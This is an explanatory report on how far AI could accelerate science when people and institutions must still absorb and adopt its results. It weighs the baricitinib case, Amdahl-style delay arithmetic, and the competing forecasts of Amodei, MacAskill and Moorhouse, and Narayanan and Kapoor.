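# How fast can science speed up when people must take in and use the results?

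## Why the speed of discovery is not the speed of science

After someone finds a result, other scientists have to check it, understand it and build on it before their field moves forward. In many fields, doctors, engineers or companies then have to put it to use. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made finding results much faster in some fields, but how much science as a whole speeds up also depends on these later steps, most of which still move at the pace of people and institutions.

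In November 2026, discovery in mathematics got far ahead of understanding. An AI-generated proof appeared of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof was some 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *The Socratic PAUSE*, report that independent researchers could compile the proof within hours, but that understanding it may take years. Successful compilation shows that the conclusion follows from the formal statement and its definitions, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the statement and definitions match the intended problem. They also cannot use the proof's methods on other problems until someone has worked out what those methods are.

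### One result from discovery to use

The arthritis drug baricitinib's path from machine-assisted discovery to hospital wards is well documented. In January 2020, scientists at BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery company in London, searched for an existing drug that might help people with severe COVID-19. Their main tool was a knowledge graph, a database of links between drugs, genes, proteins and diseases, some of them extracted from papers by software. Smith, Oechsle and colleagues (2021) describe in *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* how the team added about 40,000 relationships from recent coronavirus papers, then queried the graph in rounds, with human experts judging the answers each time. They wanted a drug that would calm the overactive immune response and also make it harder for the virus to enter cells. Richardson, Robinson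 and colleagues (2022) report in *The AI-Assisted Identification and Clinical Efficacy of Baricitinib* that three approved drugs looked capable of both, but only baricitinib seemed likely to block entry at the doses patients normally take.

That was the discovery stage, and it took weeks at most. The company published the hypothesis in *The Lancet* on 4 February. Next came absorption, when a scientist comes to understand a result well enough to use, explain or criticise it. This was unusually fast here. Emory University's *Repurposing a rheumatoid arthritis drug for COVID-19* recounts that the analysis surprised Emory researcher Schinazi, but his group quickly mobilised, and someone from the drug's maker, Eli Lilly, called him the next day. Schinazi had a head start because he already suspected that inflammation was killing patients, and a study had shown a related drug to be safe in people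 with HIV.

Checking and adoption (using a result in one's own work) then ran side by side. *Can artificial intelligence identify effective COVID-19 therapies?* (Schultz, Vera and Sinclair, July 2020) reports that laboratory researchers infected miniature lab-grown livers with the virus and confirmed both predicted effects. The evidence from treated patients covered only four people, too few to be conclusive. A stronger test, a randomised trial of more than 1,000 patients, had begun on 8 May. American Pharmaceutical Review's *BenevolentAI's Platform-Derived Hypothesis for COVID-19 Treatment Validated in NIAID Trial* reports that patients who took baricitinib with the antiviral remdesivir recovered sooner than patients on remdesivir alone. Practical use followed in November, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the drug for emergency use, nine months after the hypothesis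 appeared, according to BenevolentAI's *FDA grants emergency use authorisation for baricitinib in hospitalised COVID-19 patients* (2020). Full approval did not come until May 2022, according to University of Virginia's *EMRO News ACTT 2 Trial* (2022).

If the search had taken no time, patients would have had the drug a few weeks sooner. And almost everything about this case favoured speed, since doctors already knew the drug, a pandemic had cleared the way for trials, and the hypothesis could be stated in one sentence. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes the delays in more ordinary research: legal agreements between universities that take many months, peer-review revisions that can take years, and the years it takes to train a scientist to work independently.

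### Delay and capacity

People limit the pace of science in two ways that call for different remedies. One is delay, because the next step has to wait until somebody has absorbed the last one. The other is capacity, the number of new results that people in a field can take in per year.

A single hard result is enough to cause delay. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a 166-page AI-written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Two weeks later, mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. Plenty of people were interested in reading the proof, but reading it was slow. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

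The following month, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, and people's capacity to read them became the issue. According to DeBardeleben's *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), the company's model had worked on about 4,000 open problems, and an average result used the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Even if all the manuscripts were well written, people would still have to read them. DeBardeleben argues that independent review, correction and assimilation into the mathematical record become the bottleneck.

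A lasting shortage of capacity causes delay. Suppose the specialists in some field can absorb 100 results a year and 120 arrive each year. After five years, 100 results are waiting, and a new one at the end of the queue waits a year. Training more specialists would clear that queue, as would better ways of choosing what to skip. Neither would do much to shorten the six months a mathematician might need to understand one difficult proof.

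### The delay formula

Delay is the easier limit to put into numbers. Let *D* be the years it takes to discover a result, and *A* the years that absorption and adoption take afterwards, including whatever checks people insist on before they rely on it. In a chain where each result needs the one before, every link takes *D* + *A* years. If discovery becomes *k* times faster and absorption and adoption become *a* times faster, a link takes *D*/*k* + *A*/*a* years instead. Dividing the old time by the new gives the speed-up factor, the number of times faster the field advances than it would have without the change:

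speed-up factor = (*D* + *A*) / (*D*/*k* + *A*/*a*)

As an illustration, suppose discovery takes *D* = 2 years and absorption and adoption together take *A* = 3 years. Instant discovery shortens each link from five years to three, a speed-up of 5/3, or 1.67. Better machines cannot raise this further while *A* stays at 3. If absorption and adoption also become three times faster, the link shrinks to one year and the speed-up reaches 5.

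| | Discovery unchanged | Discovery 10 times faster | Discovery instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption and adoption unchanged | 1 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 3 times faster | 1.67 | 4.17 | 5 |
| 10 times faster | 2.17 | 10 | 16.7 |

The first row shows that going from tenfold faster discovery to instant discovery adds almost nothing to the overall speed-up. In the last column, where discovery is instant, speeding up absorption and adoption speeds up science by the same factor. With these numbers, even if discovery were instant, people would have to absorb and adopt results six times faster than they do now to reach a tenfold speed-up.

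Computer engineers know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied it in 1967 to machines with many processors. If a fraction *f* of a job can run *s* times faster, the whole job runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster, and never more than 1/(1 − *f*). In the example above, discovery takes two years out of five, so *f* is 0.4. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, uses the same share and finds that making 40% of the work 90 times faster makes the whole only about 65% faster. The limit is lower when the share is smaller. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which is about computer hardware design, gives the example of a stage that takes 20% of the time. Making that stage 20 times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.235, and making it instant would give 1.25. Economists have used the same reasoning in models where the slowest remaining tasks set the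 limit.

The formula leaves out overlap between stages, which shortens the chain. The baricitinib trial, for example, overlapped with the laboratory work. Absorption can also slow down. If people take twice as long to absorb machine-made results as human ones, then *a* is 0.5, and a field with instant discovery advances at 0.83 times its old pace, assuming that it waits for people to absorb every result. That assumption matters most, because if AI systems can build on results that no person has understood, those links in the chain no longer wait for human absorption.

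### Why parallel work does not shorten a chain

More researchers, or more copies of an AI system, can work on many problems at the same time. If each team needs five years to carry a result from the first idea to adoption, a thousand teams deliver a thousand results every five years, and ten thousand teams deliver ten thousand. But a line of research that needs four results in order still takes twenty years, because no team can start on a result until it has the one before it.

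Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models AI-assisted work with AI agents in place of the processors in Amdahl's law and decisions that need human judgement as the part that cannot be divided. Liang also invokes Brooks's law, an observation from software engineering that adding people to a late project increases the time everyone spends on communication. Liang acknowledges that the model largely assumes its main result, that human effort grows in step with the size of the task. The model is useful for separating two gains that people easily confuse. Many agents can solve more problems in the same time, a point Liang takes from Gustafson's law, a rival to Amdahl's, but getting through one long chain of work sooner is much harder.

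Parallel work does help within a link. When many agents try different routes to the same result, one may reach it early, which lowers *D*. According to DeBardeleben, OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. But using that many agents did not reduce the time needed to read the 166 pages.

### What counts as progress

So far this report has treated results as progress, but the size of a reported speed-up depends on what is counted. Output is the easiest thing to count, and by that measure some fields have sped up a great deal. One example is the degree–diameter problem, which asks for the largest network in which each point has at most a given number of connections and any two points lie within a given number of steps. Between January and early October 2026, mathematicians working with machines replaced 192 records in a public table of 126 cases. DeBardeleben, who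 reports the count, cautions that older records are incomplete and that the count does not prove AI caused the burst. Counts of records, like counts of papers, also give a trivial improvement the same weight as a great one.

Counting breakthroughs is an attempt to correct for that. Economists have scored patents higher when their wording differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones, so no patent can be scored this way until the later ones exist. A third measure is productivity, the economic output that people get from the same labour and capital. It reflects whether discoveries make a practical difference, but only after companies have adopted them, and many other things affect it too. A fourth measure is how much scientists understand. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) describes a correct result that nobody can explain as only potential progress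 by this standard. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts were a large advance by the first measure on the day they appeared, but so far they amount to almost nothing by the last two.

The best-known evidence on the pace of research measures research productivity, which Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated for various industries by dividing the rate of improvement by the number of researchers working on it. The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years for decades (Moore's law), but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the end of the period studied as in the early 1970s. For the whole US economy, an earlier working paper version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth per unit of effort had fallen 41-fold. Most of that fall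 came from the rise in effort, since productivity growth itself slowed by a factor of less than two.

If 23 times the effort did not make the economy grow faster, much more machine effort might not either. That inference needs care because the study defines an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage. Its authors concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The decline in research productivity is also not uniform. In cancer research, productivity rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the work.

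*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) posed a more serious challenge. It followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending had risen but that, for a given level of patenting, firms grew less than before. According to the Asterisk article *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by half since 1977, though the data are scattered enough that the rise is uncertain, and firms produced three times as many breakthrough patents for the same money. The article gives the example of better seeds that farmers do not buy. Crop yields would stagnate, and an economist who looked only at yields would conclude that plant breeders had run out of ideas.

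On that reading the problem is adoption, which would put it in *A* rather than *D*. But this supports only limited conclusions, because patents miss most of basic science and Asterisk attributes the problem to markets in which less productive firms keep their share, not to scientists who cannot keep up with their reading. There is also some evidence that scientists struggle to keep up. Bloom and colleagues cite earlier work by Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors were older when they first patented and worked in larger teams, and argued that people must learn more and more before they reach the frontier. The two camps disagree about where the effort went, but neither found that more research input had led to faster growth.

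### Three views of the speed-up

Forecasts of what AI will do for science differ mainly over the steps that come after or around AI's own work. Some people expect a speed-up of tenfold or more. Liang reports that one of them, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, forecasts a century of biological progress in a decade. Others think people and institutions adopt new methods so slowly that even very capable AI will take decades to change how science advances. A third group expects the limit to differ by field, depending on how much of the work machines can speed up. Duraisamy's rough guesses range from about 10 times for pure mathematics to about 1.4 times for commercial aviation.

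## The case for a tenfold speed-up or more

People who expect science to speed up tenfold or more accept that experiments, institutions and human learning all take time, but they argue that enough machine intelligence would find ways past most of these limits within a few years. Dario Amodei made the best-known version of this argument in October 2024, and the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse turned a version of it into a calculation the next year.

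### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks what would happen in the five to ten years after someone builds "powerful AI". He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. It works alone for days or weeks and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but he doesn't expect it to transform the world overnight, because he thinks there are limits to what intelligence can do.

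To work out how much it would achieve, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, so the marginal return to pilots (what one more adds) is low. He wants people to ask, in the same way, how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon.

His answer depends on what else is in short supply, and he lists five factors:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow no faster for a clever experimenter, and many experiments have to follow one another.
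- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Humans impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Amodei's examples of technologies that work but have had less effect than they could include nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

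Amodei does not list as a separate factor a scientist's need to understand a result before using it. He comes closest under the first factor, where he says that anything involving communication with people takes time.

Much of the argument's force comes from his next claim, that a limit that binds at first may loosen later because intelligence "routes around" it. Researchers who have to wait for animal experiments can look for a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. If they lack data, they can design a better instrument, and if clinical trials are slow, they can improve the trial system. Today's slowest step therefore doesn't set the speed of science permanently, because researchers can work on that step too. Of the five factors, he treats only physical laws as absolute.

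Amodei applies this to biology, where he once worked. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would give 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. The same few people tend to make many of these discoveries, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on luck. Many could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could edit genes.

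Amodei is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments must wait for the results of others. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, since he believes most of the big discoveries don't depend on each other and AI could pursue them in parallel. That pace is possible only if biology consists of many short chains of dependent results and few long ones. Amodei bases his view that most discoveries are independent on his experience as a biologist, not on data.

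To support his case, he notes that important discoveries often wait years because the scientific community won't support a promising direction, and he cites the inventor of mRNA vaccines. This could also count against him, because in such cases someone already had the idea and colleagues were slow to take it up. If colleagues stayed that slow, having ten times as many good ideas would help much less.

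Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about inventing technology, because economies involve more human constraints. He worries that some people will refuse AI's benefits, though he expects most to eventually accept them when the choice is individual. In a footnote, he guesses that the pace he describes is close to the fastest that society can absorb "without extreme turbulence".

### Amodei's forecast since 2024

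Amodei has kept the forecast. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay about AI's dangers, repeats his definition of powerful AI. In August 2026 he restated the figure of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* reports that in November he told prospective investors that in under ten years AI could make four diseases, including cancer and Alzheimer's, no longer major unsolved problems. It also points out that the 2024 timeline depended on powerful AI arriving first. Amodei thought that might happen as early as 2026, so even on his earliest date the ten years would run until 2036.

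However, in a July 2026 interview described in IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*, he said that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year. He cited limits in current AI, the infrastructure around research, and researchers' ability to use the technology. The last reason is an adoption problem, and it is more specific than anything on his 2024 list.

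### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) start by comparing growth in AI and human research effort. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers needed to contribute as much. They estimate that each year, efficiency gains let the same hardware run about ten times as many copies of a model at a given level of ability, while the hardware available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these increase AI research effort about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

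As long as AI contributes only a small part of research, its growth barely affects the total. That changes around parity, when AI and human effort are equal, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is likely within two decades. In their conservative scenario for the decade after parity, training runs stop getting larger and AI does not speed up its own development, but research effort still grows fivefold a year, which multiplies it by about ten million over the decade. In their aggressive scenario, the 25-fold annual growth continues and multiplies research effort by about a hundred trillion.

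More effort does not bring progress in proportion, so they use a standard economic formula that allows for diminishing returns:

*g* = *α* × *S*^0.75 × *T*^−2.4

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate of technology, *S* is research effort, *T* is the current level of technology, and *α* is a constant. The exponent 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating work and getting in each other's way, so 100 times the effort gives only about 32 times the progress. The exponent −2.4 allows for ideas getting harder to find, so each time technology doubles, the same effort yields less than a fifth of the growth it did before. Both numbers come from Bloom and colleagues, who assumed the first and then estimated the second from US data for 1930 to 2015.

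If effort grows 4% a year, technology grows 1.25% a year by the formula, which multiplies its level by about 3.5 over a century. To fit that century of progress into a decade, technology has to grow ten times as fast. Effort must first jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10. It must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, or 29-fold over the decade, because new ideas get harder to find. In total, effort must increase about 620-fold.

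The conservative scenario gives a figure of ten million. MacAskill and Moorhouse put that into the formula and find that technology advances by more than 300 years' worth in ten years, a speed-up factor above 30. Their estimate of AI growth could therefore be much too high, and technology would still advance by a century's worth in a decade.

### Physical experiments

Scientists also need laboratories, equipment and time for experiments to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these needs will slow progress, but give several reasons why a century of progress in a decade is still more likely than not. AI could plan each experiment very carefully, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Companies would have good reason to build more laboratories and, later, robots to run them. And because overall progress is an average, fast fields such as mathematics and computer science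 could make up for slow ones. A footnote weakens this last point, because a sector that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy. Farming once employed most American workers and now produces less than 1% of US output.

They suppose that thinking accounts for 70% of research input and physical work and equipment for 30%. If the physical part doesn't grow at all, thinking must grow nearly 10,000-fold (620 to the power 1/0.7) to match a 620-fold increase in both. That is still far below ten million. But the method assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing equipment, no matter how far thinking outgrows it.

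MacAskill and Moorhouse also report a less favourable version, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell. AI researchers might first do the tasks that can run in parallel, leaving almost nothing but experiments that must be done one after another. In this version, progress rises with the logarithm of effort, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount. Ten million times the effort then gives about 13 times the normal growth rate, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear" on this assumption. It is weaker still if effort takes the whole decade to grow ten-million-fold, because the speed-up would then average about seven, giving about 70 years of progress instead of 100.

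### What five AI researchers expected

Some evidence on which version is closer comes from researchers themselves. In March 2024, interviewers for the research organisation Forethought spoke to five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes the scenario the interviewers presented. Thirty digital copies replace each employee of the company. The copies have the same skills but think 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times the mental labour, while its computing power for experiments keeps growing at the usual rate. The interviewees first reconsidered a project they had worked on, then estimated how quickly AI as a whole would advance.

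| Researcher | Estimate for AI progress | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' progress in 2, 10 years' in 4 or 5, 30 years' in 10 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 5 years' progress in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years' progress in 0.3, 10 years' in 3 or 4 | 10, then 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years' progress in 1, 10 years' in 1 or 2 | 3, then 5 to 10 |

Only one researcher estimated a speed-up of more than tenfold. Most of the researchers named computing time for experiments as the main bottleneck, and one said that experiments were already waiting for it. Small experiments can replace some large ones, but certain methods work only at large scale. One interviewee pointed to robotics, where real-world data is scarce. Another worried that the copies would create work for each other, such as reviewing each other's code.

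The people in Forethought's sample disagreed widely about how far better planning could help. One thought that setting priorities better might speed a project up by 10 to 100 times, while another thought it hardly mattered. Forethought warns that the sample was small, came from its own contacts and probably leaned towards people who expect fast progress. A much larger survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technology advance more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument roughly even odds of being broadly right.

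The interview estimates are lower than MacAskill and Moorhouse's main formula predicts. With an exponent of 0.75, 900 times the labour should give about 164 times the progress at first, and about 36 times if physical inputs stay fixed. Trammell's logarithmic version gives about six times, well within the researchers' range of 2 to 20. The comparison is rough, because the formula describes a whole economy and the interviews concern a single field, but it favours Trammell's more cautious version. The imaginary company also had no human employees left who needed to understand anything, so the researchers' estimates already assume that no time is spent on human absorption.

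### Answers to the adoption problem

Supporters of a large speed-up have three replies to the objection that people will be too slow to take up the results.

AI can explain what it finds. One interviewee expected AI workers to log every experiment, with the reason for running it and what they learned. Good explanations would shorten the time people need to absorb results, but perhaps not by the factor of six that the earlier example required for a tenfold speed-up.

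Institutions can also move fast when the gains are large. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, and that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months because they worked very well. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that competition would put pressure on any country that held back. This is a good argument about spectacular results, but it applies less well to the modest results that make up much of science.

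The boldest reply is that AI can build on AI results without waiting for people. Amodei's "virtual biologist" chooses experiments as well as analysing their results. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat AI effort as a substitute for human effort throughout.

The third reply matters most, because explanations and willing institutions only shorten the human steps. A thirtyfold speed-up is plausible only if most steps don't involve people.

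MacAskill and Moorhouse do not expect people to keep up with a tenfold acceleration. They compare it to a century in which technology changed as much as it really did but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They consider this dangerous because people would make momentous decisions in a hurry, but they do not treat it as slowing the technology itself, and their formula has no term for absorption or adoption.

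Proponents of a tenfold speed-up mention fixed lags of a few years, which they think would postpone the fast decade without cancelling it. That is right if the lag comes once, at the end. If results take three years to reach users while research continues without them, the century of progress arrives in year 13 instead of year 10. But if researchers must absorb and adopt each result before starting on the next, the three-year lag recurs at every step. A century of research at five years a step contains 20 steps, so the lags alone would take 60 years even if discovery were instant.

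The exponents have a related weakness because they come from a period when every additional researcher could use other people's work as well as produce more of it, so the number of readers grew with the number of results. If AI multiplies the results but people still have to read them, the historical relationship between effort and progress may not hold. And if Fort and colleagues are right, some of what the formula treats as ideas getting harder to find is really a failure to use ideas already found. Research would then be more productive than MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, and adoption would matter more.

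## The case that slow adoption holds progress to decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people and institutions will need decades to put even very capable AI to full use. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Three months later they argued that AI could even slow science down.

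### Why new technologies take decades to matter

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" technology to mean things like electricity and the internet, so they expect large but slow effects. They divide the path from a technical advance to its effects into four stages. The examples come from Narayanan's slides on the essay.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method | Large language models, the systems behind chatbots |
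| Innovation | Companies turn the method into products | An AI code editor |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product | Individuals making simple apps |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and organisations, habits and laws change to suit it | Extreme personalisation |

Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does little to speed up the other stages. Narayanan and Kapoor take their main example from the economic historian Paul David, who studied how American factories switched to electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines. They also had to change how they organised, hired and trained workers, and they could only learn how to make these changes by trial and error.

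Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same lag with AI. In August 2024, 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. People need time to change how they work, even when a company can release a product to everyone at once.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The two had earlier examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Caution can be sensible. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors'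 own diagnoses.

They expect similar limits when AI has to discover something new. That will probably require experiments on people or organisations, from drug trials to tests of economic policy, and societies won't let such experiments multiply freely. In a later essay they point out that no AI, however capable, can fully do a medical researcher's job unless society lets it run large experiments on people.

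### How much of this applies to research

Most of these examples are about a technology spreading through an economy. If society had to adopt each scientific result before anyone could start on the next, science would hardly speed up. Suppose discovery takes two years and adoption takes 20. The delay formula then gives a speed-up factor of only 1.1, even if discovery becomes instant.

Researchers rarely have to wait that long, though. The next step in a line of research needs only one capable team that has absorbed the previous result, whereas electrification involved thousands of factories. Research can therefore move ahead even if slow diffusion delays its benefits to the public for decades. Medicine is a partial exception, because researchers learn a lot from treatments that hospitals already use.

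Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay gives good reasons to expect the economy to transform slowly, but it doesn't settle how fast research could go, and they needed a separate argument for that.

### The production–progress paradox

Narayanan and Kapoor's *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025) starts from what they call the production–progress paradox. Scientists published about 500 times as many papers a year in 2015 as in 1900, but they write that progress, by every available measure, stayed constant or slowed.

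Besides Bloom and colleagues' work on research productivity, they cite several attempts to measure breakthroughs directly. One group found that the number of "disruptive" papers and patents stayed roughly constant while the total rose sharply. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, and the scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. Matt Clancy found that about 90% of the papers behind the 1970 Nobel prizes were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 only half were.

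None of these measures is very reliable. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it drew on, so a change in citation habits could look like a decline in originality. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and earned its creators a Nobel prize, was not disruptive by this measure. Prizes now go to older work, which could mean that great discoveries are rarer, or just that scientists take longer to recognise them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge such problems. They are confident that progress has slowed relative to the money and people going into science, but less sure about progress overall.

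Some economists say science has slowed because scientists have already made the easy discoveries. Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains slowdowns within fields at best, because new tools keep opening fields, such as genetics and computer science, that have easy discoveries of their own. They find it more plausible that science has slowed partly because scientists publish so much.

### Adding lanes before a toll booth

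They compare AI companies and science funders to planners who add lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. Suppose 1,000 cars arrive each hour and the booth can handle only that many. If extra lanes raise arrivals to 1,500, no more cars get through, and the queue grows by 500 every hour. In science, the cars are papers, and the booth is whatever turns them into progress, above all scientists' attention.

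The image explains why more papers might not help, but not why they would do harm. In the example, 1,000 cars an hour still get through, so progress would fall only if the extra traffic slowed the booth itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest how that could happen. Each scientist can read only so many papers a year. As the number of papers grows, readers fall back on work that is already famous, as Johan Chu and James Evans found in large fields, and an unusual idea is more likely to go unnoticed. This gives researchers good reason to avoid risky work, and universities add to the pressure by judging them on how many papers they publish. Peter Higgs, who won a Nobel prize in physics, said he would not have been productive enough to get a job in modern academia. AI strengthens all these pressures by making papers easier to produce.

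The delay formula shows how much longer absorption and adoption would have to take for faster discovery to slow science down. In the earlier example, discovery takes two years, and absorption and adoption take three. Making discovery ten times faster cuts it to 0.2 years, so the field would move more slowly than before only if absorption and adoption took more than 1.6 times as long as they do now. That is a large increase, but not an absurd one if scientists must sort through many times more papers.

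There are signs that checking has become slower. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), in the journal *Science*, reports that having people check AI-generated papers is creating bottlenecks and making publishing slower and more expensive. However, scientists can often read a paper before a journal publishes it, so slower publishing needn't delay the uptake of results by the same amount.

Scientists can also lose time by building on mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor report that errors in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields, even before generative AI. They write in their two essays that companies introduce AI slowly, partly because they lose customers if a product is bad. Scientists face less of a penalty for mistakes, so they have adopted AI tools much faster than their institutions have learned to check the results.

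### Flawed theories and lost understanding

AI could also keep wrong theories alive by making them more useful. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth corrected their predictions by adding epicycles, small circles on top of the main orbits. The predictions became so good that astronomers could not choose between this theory and the Sun-centred one on accuracy alone. The Sun-centred theory won because it was much simpler. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI will produce the equivalent of epicycles in many fields. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 10 million planetary orbits. The model predicted orbits very well but did not learn the law of gravity behind them.

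This shows that good prediction doesn't require understanding, but not that AI has made any field keep a wrong theory longer. Narayanan and Kapoor give no example of this happening.

A real case supports their last argument, that solving problems too quickly can drive away the people needed for later work. As a graduate student, the mathematician William Thurston proved many of the most important theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians began advising students to avoid the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Many interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard to follow, and mathematicians earn credit mainly by proving theorems. Few people stayed to learn what he knew, and Thurston believed that neighbouring areas advanced more slowly as a result.

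If AI did the same to many fields, it would produce more results while reducing those fields' capacity to absorb them. But this is only one case, and the account of it is Thurston's own. The remedy may also be simpler than slowing AI down. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could help people understand proofs if universities and funders reward understanding, and that understanding matters less in work with a practical goal, such as weather forecasting.

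A reader of the essay's repost on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay discusses AI like the language models of July 2025, while forecasters such as Amodei are talking about very different future systems. The objection weakens the argument about errors, since better AI may make fewer of them, but it has less force against the argument about attention, because better AI would give people even more to read.

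### Ideas that reach few firms

Some economists also think the main problem is getting ideas used, but they look at companies. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* draws on the patent study by Fort and colleagues, who found no shortage of new ideas. In its account, individual firms still turn ideas into growth about as well as they used to, but something else has lowered growth at all firms.

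Fort and colleagues did not try to identify the cause. One possible cause is that ideas now spread more slowly from the most productive firms to the rest, as the economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates argue. This would fit several trends, including higher profit margins, fewer new firms and markets in which a few companies dominate. Other explanations may fit too. Economic Innovation Group also mentions slower workforce growth and lobbying by large firms.

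The evidence applies only indirectly to research. A company may profit by keeping rivals from using its ideas, whereas academic scientists usually want others to use theirs. But as more research moves into AI companies, more of it could be kept from others. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that the AI industry already seemed to be sharing less of its knowledge.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

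The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to transform the world within years, objects in its reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the boldest will set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group thinks this is because people can consult a general-purpose AI much as they would an assistant, without first reorganising their workplace.

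AI companies are the boldest users of AI. They face little regulation and know the technology well, so the group expects them to use AI to improve AI until it far exceeds human ability. Such a system could help remove other obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. The group also thinks learning from the real world need not be slow. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, but some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, so a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would need far less time.

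The figures on doctors and lawyers are weaker evidence than they look. They count anyone who uses AI at all, however little it has changed their work. They also measure adoption of a tool, but the speed of science depends on how soon people adopt its results. A doctor can start using ChatGPT in an afternoon, but a new drug that AI discovers still needs trials.

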